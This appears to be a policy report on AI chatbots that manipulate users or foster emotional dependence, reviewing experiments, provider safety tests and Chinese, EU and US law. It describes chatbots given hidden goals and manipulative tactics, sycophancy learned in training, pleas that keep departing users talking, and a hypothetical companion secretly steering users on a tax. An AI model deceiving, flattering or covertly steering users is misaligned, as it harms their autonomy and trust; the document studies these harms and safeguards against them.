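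People with the display moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for people without it, a reduction of 78%. They also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0), but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less than their trust. They confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% of messages they didn't push back at all.

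The chatbot planned each tactic before writing, and the display relied on these plans, which it would not have in ordinary use. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. When two of them labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. A deployed version would therefore need either a provider willing to disclose its own manipulation or a much better detector.

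The trial also didn't include an honest chatbot. A display that made people distrust all advice would have looked just as successful, so the next test should measure how much good advice people reject. It is unclear how much the explanations added to the initial warning. "Sponsored" labels and warnings about a biased writing assistant did little in earlier experiments. This suggests that the details matter, but those experiments differed in many other ways. Smith and colleagues worry that the display could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot when they should leave.

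Less evidence supports reminding users that they are talking to a machine. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people judged a dispute the same way whether or not they knew a reply came from an AI. The voters whose opinions shifted in the 2024 American experiment also knew they were talking to a chatbot. Most users who are attached to a companion presumably know it's an AI. A reminder might still help a child, or an adult who is starting to believe the companion is conscious, but these experiments didn't test that.

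OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. It isn't known whether such prompts reduce dependence, partly because long sessions may not cause it. A good test would measure weekly hours of use and contact with other people, since someone who closes the app may reopen it ten minutes later. Companion apps could also stop pressing users to stay when they try to leave. In the farewell experiment, people left 26 to 82 seconds sooner when the chatbot simply said goodbye.

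Nguyen and colleagues propose responding to repeated patterns of behaviour, with stronger measures as the signs of dependence accumulate. A timer can't distinguish a dependent user from someone practising Spanish for two hours. Open models detected 12 of the study's 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one configuration, although the results are uncertain for behaviours that only a few users showed. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained any of the behaviours, so a provider would have to analyse long stretches of private conversation to find a pattern. The study tested detection but not whether intervening helps.

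### What do providers test before release?

Google tests manipulation on people as well as in transcripts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers told some versions of the model to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. They gave other versions the hidden goal without a list of tactics and told them not to deceive.

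In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies with the list and 8.8% without it. The two versions did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people, and both generally influenced people more than the cards did. In the supplement experiments, the version without the list strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A provider therefore can't conclude that a model is safe by counting manipulative phrases, or by testing it on one subject in one country.

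The cards are an awkward comparison because they are static and also tell people different things from the chatbot. An honest chatbot would have been a better comparison for measuring how much manipulation adds.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls these evaluations the foundation of its manipulation tests. They are also relevant to a threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably cause severe harm. Google describes the threshold as exploratory.

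Google's framework treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. A decision by Google to favour an advertiser would not clearly count. Google also argues against very costly security for manipulative models, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and considers social defences viable. Those defences may include lessons and warnings, for which the evidence is still narrow.

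OpenAI has published more about emotional reliance. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, and with GPT-5.1 it confirmed that these tests were part of its review before release. In the tests, another language model checks whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a ChatGPT update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced replies falling short of OpenAI's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. These numbers describe the model's replies, and users could still become dependent on a model that breaks no rule.

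OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that other companies and independent researchers can also use. One model plays the user in a conversation with the model being tested, and a third model grades the conversation. Petri can test for sycophancy and for replies that encourage delusions, but a conversation between models doesn't measure how a person would react.

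Public tests allow comparisons between companies' models. DarkBench checks single replies for manipulative design, such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. *CogManip* (2026) scores multi-turn conversations. Four of the 13 models it tested had clearly higher manipulation scores than the rest: DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. Google's own testing evidently did not prevent Gemini 3.1 Pro's high score. All four models also ranked high on a general measure of ability, so more capable models may tend to manipulate more. But GPT-5.4, the second most capable model tested, was not among the four, which suggests that developers can make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

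### Less flattery and published instructions

A provider can also try to remove sycophancy during training. In the simplest version of the model by Shapira and colleagues, training rewards an agreeing answer with a bonus of

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that raters prefer it to a correction. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the bonus is about 0.41. Suppose the provider subtracts exactly that amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a falsehood. A model that agreed with the falsehood 20% of the time before training will then still do so 20% of the time afterwards, instead of 65% after strong training.

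This calculation shows how to stop training from making the problem worse, but the original 20% remains. It also assumes that the provider can tell when the user is wrong. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that a provider may lose customers if its model flatters them less.

Publishing system prompts can expose deliberate steering, provided the company leaves nothing out. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI does the same for Grok. A published prompt does not show preferences from post-training. If a provider also offers the same model through an API, auditors could run it with the published prompt and compare its answers with those from the public app. If the answers consistently differed, auditors would have reason to ask the company why.

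### Checks from outside

Independent audits work best on specific promises, such as OpenAI's promise to keep ChatGPT's advertisements separate from its answers. Safety reports increasingly include outside testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on outside tests for chemical, biological and other risks. To test for manipulation, outsiders would need access to unreleased models and enough participants to measure the effect on people.

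Most of the experiments on hidden steering used chatbots whose instructions the researchers had written. They show what a model can do to people, but not what a commercial service is doing to its users. A provider could find out by switching off a feature for a random group of users. For example, it could stop a companion chatbot from ending each message with a question. Outsiders can't run this test without the provider's help.

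Long-term studies could use conversations that users donate, and many people seem willing to donate them. In an earlier survey that Nguyen and colleagues drew on, 167 of 303 companion users agreed to share their conversations. But among the participants whose records had usable dates, half had a history spanning less than about two and a half hours, which is too short to show dependence developing.

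Researchers could also pay people to stop using AI. Economists once paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site and compared their well-being with that of users who stayed, and Steinhardt cites this study as a model for research on AI. The same design could test whether giving up an AI companion reduces loneliness or only replaces one habit with another. Such studies will be harder to run if people come to need AI for work. Researchers also couldn't ethically assign anyone to a chatbot that encourages delusions.

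### Could a safety test teach manipulation?

Because studies on people are slow, Steinhardt proposes testing models on simulated users as well. But a simulation good enough to predict what influences people could also help a company influence them. A developer could, for example, try thousands of replies on the simulated users and keep whichever made them stay longest. One reader of Steinhardt's essay said the hardest part is making a test that detects dangerous effects but is no use for optimising them.

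Steinhardt answers by separating a model's behaviour from its long-term effects on people. A simulated user can test behaviour if it is realistic enough that the model treats it as it would treat a person. For example, a simulated teenager could tell an AI companion that they were skipping school to talk to it, and the evaluator would see whether the companion encouraged them. This test doesn't require predicting what a year of such conversations would do to a teenager, which Steinhardt would study in real people.

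Simulated users would also let evaluators test every model in the same conversations. Steinhardt's point that an unscrupulous company can already experiment on its real users is convincing about large providers but less so about small groups. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model more persuasive with a system that picked its replies by predicting how people would react, and they needed more than 56,000 real conversations to train that system. A realistic public simulator could let a group that can't afford to collect that many conversations do the same.

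Current simulations may be too crude for this, which also limits their value as tests. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation. If simulations improve, evaluators could publish the scores and restrict access to the simulator, though this would make their results harder to check. Detectors of dependence raise a similar problem, because the users they identify as needing help would also find it hard to refuse an offer.

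### Which security practices carry over?

Security teams use threat modelling to list who might attack a system, how they would do it and what they could gain. The method carries over well to manipulation, provided that a company offering AI companions also lists people with legitimate control, such as its owner, its advertising staff and a future buyer. A company that considered the future buyer might decide to delete old chats before it runs out of money.

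Separation of duties means that no single person can make a sensitive change. For a chatbot, a second employee would have to approve every edit to the system prompt. The software would have to enforce this, because whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around xAI's review. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders who might misuse a manipulative model, but these do little about an employee who needs access to do their job. Google recommends a higher security level for models that greatly speed up AI research, and at that level it suggests measures to prevent anyone from gaining access alone. Even a rule requiring two people fails if the owner can order both to approve a change.

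A change log records who changed what, when and why. It should cover post-training, search sources and advertising rules as well as the prompt. The log would be more useful if the provider also saved the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before each change. An auditor who later suspected a slight bias towards one brand of boiler could then compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones.

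Incident reporting, as practised in security, applies in part to these harms. After releasing a sycophantic update, OpenAI explained which tests had missed the problem, which let other companies check for the same gap. But security teams often learn of incidents from alarms, and no alarm goes off when a user slowly drifts away from friends. Providers would need to look for such harm through surveys, complaints and long-term studies.

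Other security practices transfer badly. Access controls can't protect users from a provider that is authorised to change its own service. Virus scanners recognise known patterns in files, but manipulative tactics are hard to identify in text, and their presence doesn't reliably predict whether anyone will change their mind. Aydin describes trained users as "Firewall Zero", but a lonely person may not apply their training as consistently as a firewall applies its rules, for example late at night.

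Security teams contain many attacks by disconnecting the affected machine, but disconnecting an AI companion can hurt the people who depend on it. A safer response would be to restore the previous version of the model and keep users' chats and saved memories.

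## What do laws require of providers?

China, the European Union and the United States all regulate AI companions to some degree, but none of them has a general ban on secretly steering users. China's rules are the most direct about emotional dependence. The EU bans manipulation that does significant harm, and American companion laws deal mostly with suicide and the protection of minors. These are the main rules in force on 6 December 2026:

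| Target | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Ban on psychological manipulation that harms users' rights | Ban on manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | General law against deceptive business practices |
| Emotional dependence | Ban on inducing it; reminder after every two hours of use | No specific rule in the AI Act | No specific federal rule for adults |
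| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Ban on harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age | State rules, such as break reminders in California |
| Advertising | Must be recognisable | Must be recognisable | Must be recognisable |
| Ownership | No rule in the companion measures | No rule in the AI Act | Security review of some foreign takeovers |

### Hidden influence

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes that the EU made in July 2026. To prove a breach of the ban on manipulation, an authority has to show four things:

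1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that secretly steered a man in debt towards a payday loan could meet all four conditions. A chatbot that secretly promoted running shoes would probably not meet the fourth, because unsuitable shoes rarely cause significant harm.

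The act is harder to apply to sycophancy because of the word "purposefully": a model can become sycophantic without anyone instructing it to flatter. However, according to the act's preamble, a provider need not have intended the harm.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", and the system must again be likely to cause significant harm. An 80-year-old widower might be covered because of his age, but it is less clear that a lonely 40-year-old man with a steady job would be.

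The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these bans. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they interpret vulnerability broadly enough to include emotional susceptibility, and give addictive reward schedules as an example of exploitation. But they list AI companions designed to be more engaging without manipulating users among the systems unlikely to cause significant harm. The guidelines are not binding, and each case needs its own assessment, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

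National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision highly fragmented. Italy's data protection authority used a different law in 2025 to fine Luka, the company behind the AI companion Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had no effective way to check users' ages.

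Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. The EU's AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and enforce on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Since the same date, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The July amendments gave providers of older systems more time to mark AI-generated content, but AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* confirms that this delay doesn't apply to systems that talk directly to people. A companion can satisfy the duty by stating that it is an AI, without revealing whose interests it serves.

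China also bans psychological manipulation, but only if it leads users to unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights. American regulators would have to rely mainly on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act clearly covers a company that promises independent advice and then takes payment for what it recommends, but it applies less clearly when the company has promised nothing and everything its chatbot says is true.

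### Emotional dependence

China's Interim Measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character and way of communicating, and that provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work and study tools are exempt if they involve no such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of all 32 articles, shows how specific some of the duties are:

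- A provider must not flatter users so excessively that they become dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also can't make replacing social contact or controlling users' psychology a goal of the service.
- It must remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. If a user seems to be growing dependent, it must also display a prominent notice that the replies come from an AI.
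- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not use further conversation to keep them. This would rule out the pleas that kept people talking in the farewell experiment.
- Users must be able to copy and delete their chats. The provider needs consent to give chats to a third party, and separate consent to train models on sensitive ones, unless another law says otherwise.
- If a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

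Providers must also file a security assessment with the provincial internet regulator before they launch a service or add related features. They must file another when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, or when it may pose a risk to national security. Among other things, the assessment covers training data, how the provider handles crises, and how long people use the service. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though it is the main reason for the rules.

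The document protects the government from criticism as well as lonely users from exploitation. Its first article lists protecting national security among its aims. Companions must not generate content that harms the state's interests or violates core socialist values, or draw state secrets out of users.

Where no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious violation is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop providing the service, which can accompany the fine, is a much bigger threat to a large company.

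Tencent removed custom companions from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. On 15 July, ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. The Measures don't ban companions for adults, so the companies went further than the text required. They cited uncertainty, since regulators had not yet issued detailed standards, as Lv (2026) reports in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*.

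The Measures require providers to give notice before closing a service but set no minimum period. Users of the two apps got about ten days' notice and could save their conversations by exporting them or taking screenshots. In *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026), a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend describes crying for days. Some users tried to recreate their companions by uploading their chats to other apps.

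ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Separating companions from general assistants may make the companions easier to supervise, but it also sends the users most attached to them to a product built around that attachment. According to Just Security, some smaller apps kept running.

It is too early to say how strictly China will enforce the Measures. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps by September, but the campaign targeted AI misuse in general, including false news and impersonation.

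Europe has no law as direct. *KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, November 2026) says European law has so far offered little protection against emotional dependence and manipulation. It cites an investigation by Germany's federation of consumer organisations in which Meta AI told a user that their time together in the kitchen, with soup and salad, had been a lovely moment for it too. Such a reply could deepen a user's attachment, but it probably wouldn't meet the Article 5 test by itself.

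### Minors and American law

New York's AI companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, protects users of all ages. Operators must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are talking to a machine, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

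California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol against content that encourages suicide. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed this restriction before passing the bill.

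Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Just Security, they prohibit some manipulative tactics when the user is a minor, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment. A chatbot message such as "You're leaving already?" could therefore become illegal when sent to a 16-year-old in Washington but remain legal when sent to an adult.

China is stricter on this point. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode. China's real-name registration should make minors easier to identify than in the United States, but a child can still register with a parent's phone number.

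Congress has concentrated on minors too. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companions and limit harm to children. These orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. Almost a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

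American courts have had to apply older law to these cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her lawyers argued that the app was a defective product. In a product claim, a plaintiff can challenge a design, such as the lack of age checks, without asking a court to ban particular words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

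Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms. The settlements left no final ruling on whether a provider is liable for the attachment its product creates. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. More families sued OpenAI that November.

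Lawsuits can compensate people and make internal documents public, but they come after the harm, and compensation depends on the company having money. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows the weakness of relying on them, because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company and leaves the people suing to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

### Advertising

All three legal systems require advertisements to be recognisable, whether a person or an AI writes them. EU consumer law bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content or as an ordinary search result, and the Federal Trade Commission treats disguised advertisements as deceptive. A chatbot that secretly favoured a sponsor would therefore probably break the law in all three places, and existing rules cover this kind of hidden steering better than any other.

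However, these laws mostly require a label, and in the e-book experiment a label and a warning fell far short of undoing the chatbots' persuasion. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because its preamble says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. To protect people's choices, a law would also have to regulate the persuasion, for example by forbidding chatbots to argue for a sponsor in their answers.

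### Should governments review foreign-owned companions?

China's rules for AI companions probably don't apply to services based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They cover services offered to the public in China, so a Chinese company could offer Americans a companion without the same safeguards. *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, makes this point. It calls on the United States to examine foreign ownership, access to users' data and the use of companions to spread propaganda.

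FDD wants the Federal Trade Commission to share the findings of its companion inquiry with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security through a process modelled on Team Telecom, a group of American security agencies that reviews foreign participation in telecommunications. When a company with significant foreign ownership applies for certain licences, the communications regulator can refer the application to this group. The group may recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions, such as storing data in the United States.

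The comparison is imperfect in practice. A telephone company needs a licence, so the government can review the company when it applies and refuse the licence. Anyone can publish a companion app without one, so FDD's version would assess risks but would not by itself give anyone the power to block a service.

Another American committee can already review foreign takeovers of companies that hold sensitive personal data. The Chinese company Kunlun sold the dating app Grindr in 2020 because the committee required it to. This is a close precedent for a foreign bid for a companion app's chats. The committee's review wouldn't help with an app that a foreign company built itself, or with an American owner who had political aims. In the Character.AI sale, the public learned who was backing the bidder only after a judge insisted.

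There is also no confirmed case of a state using an AI companion to manipulate people, so an outright ban on foreign ownership would be hard to justify. Requiring providers to disclose their owners and where they store chats would be much less burdensome, and would also help users who worry about domestic owners.

### One companion under three legal systems

Suppose an app for adults lets people create an AI romantic partner. Its owner opposes a planned tax on large fortunes, and every companion has a hidden instruction to mention the tax's drawbacks whenever the user talks about money. The companions say clearly that they are AI, and everything they say about the tax is true.

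In the EU, the app complies with Article 50 because users know that they are talking to a machine. The hidden instruction could count as a purposefully manipulative technique under Article 5, but the other conditions are hard to meet. Hidden persuasion had little effect in the eight-week field experiment, so an authority would struggle to show that the app had changed anyone's decision. It would also have to show significant harm, and the preamble mainly describes harm to health and finances, which does not include a changed vote.

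Two other European laws may be more useful. Since October 2025, rules on political advertising have required a label and the sponsor's name on messages designed to influence votes or legislation, including some that an organisation produces in-house. It is unclear whether a sentence that a model writes for one person in a private chat counts as such a message. Data protection law would also normally require the company to get a user's explicit consent if the companion chose its arguments based on political opinions the user had confided.

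In China, whether an owner can legally use a companion to promote a cause in secret depends on the cause. The ban on psychological manipulation has much the same gap as Article 5, because someone has to show an unreasonable decision and harm to the user's rights. The rule against making control of users' psychology a goal might apply if a regulator interpreted it that way. If the cause conflicted with core socialist values, promoting it would be illegal even if the companion did so openly. An owner who secretly promoted the government's own policies would face much less legal risk.

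In the United States, the companion would not break California's or New York's law if it had the required suicide protocol. The Federal Trade Commission might have a case if the company had advertised its companions as politically neutral. Otherwise the owner would probably argue that the instruction is political speech, which the Constitution strongly protects. If the companion urged people to vote for a particular candidate, campaign finance law might require the owner to report the spending.

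The companion therefore does not clearly break a rule in any of the three systems. That would change in the EU if it persuaded users who were attached to it to give their savings to the owner's campaign, because the financial harm would be much easier to prove.

### Objections to these rules

Free speech is the most serious obstacle in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a government may not force social media platforms to change their selection of posts to achieve what it considers a better balance. A provider could argue that the views it trains into a model deserve the same protection. The reply is that users can't judge a speaker whose aims are hidden, and that an owner who must disclose those aims can still argue for them. The field experiment supports the second point, because open persuasion worked much better than hidden persuasion, so a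 duty to disclose would hardly silence the owner.

*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026) criticises China's Measures for unclear concepts, for leaving it uncertain which companies they bind, and for using too simple a test of who is vulnerable. It proposes considering users' mental condition and separating the duties of companies that provide a service directly from those of companies that do so indirectly. Separating the duties would be fairer to a business that only supplies the model, but judging users' mental condition would require even more surveillance of private chats. Specific duties avoid much of the vagueness, because a company can more easily tell whether its app lets people leave than whether its flattery is "excessive".

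The charge of paternalism is strongest when a rule takes a companion away from an adult who benefits from it. A 22-year-old designer whom Fu interviewed had relied on AI for support when she moved to a city where she knew nobody her own age. She suspects, as many in China do, that the government wants women to have more children and sees AI boyfriends as competition. The Measures don't mention birth rates. Supporters can reply that someone who finds it hard to stop is not choosing freely, but this applies to a minority of users and doesn't justify removing the product for everyone. Requiring an easy exit and banning emotional pressure help dependent users without taking anything from the others.

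Rules against manipulation also give governments power over what models say. China's Measures make the same regulator responsible for emotional dependence and political loyalty, and require companies to monitor emotional conversations closely enough to spot a crisis. A government that wanted to silence critics could call their arguments manipulation. Democracies can reduce this danger by letting courts decide what counts as manipulation and by banning methods rather than opinions. For example, a rule that required providers to reveal any instruction to favour a political cause would apply equally to a companion that opposed a tax and one that supported it. Enforcing it would still require inspectors who had access to system prompts and training records and were independent of the government.
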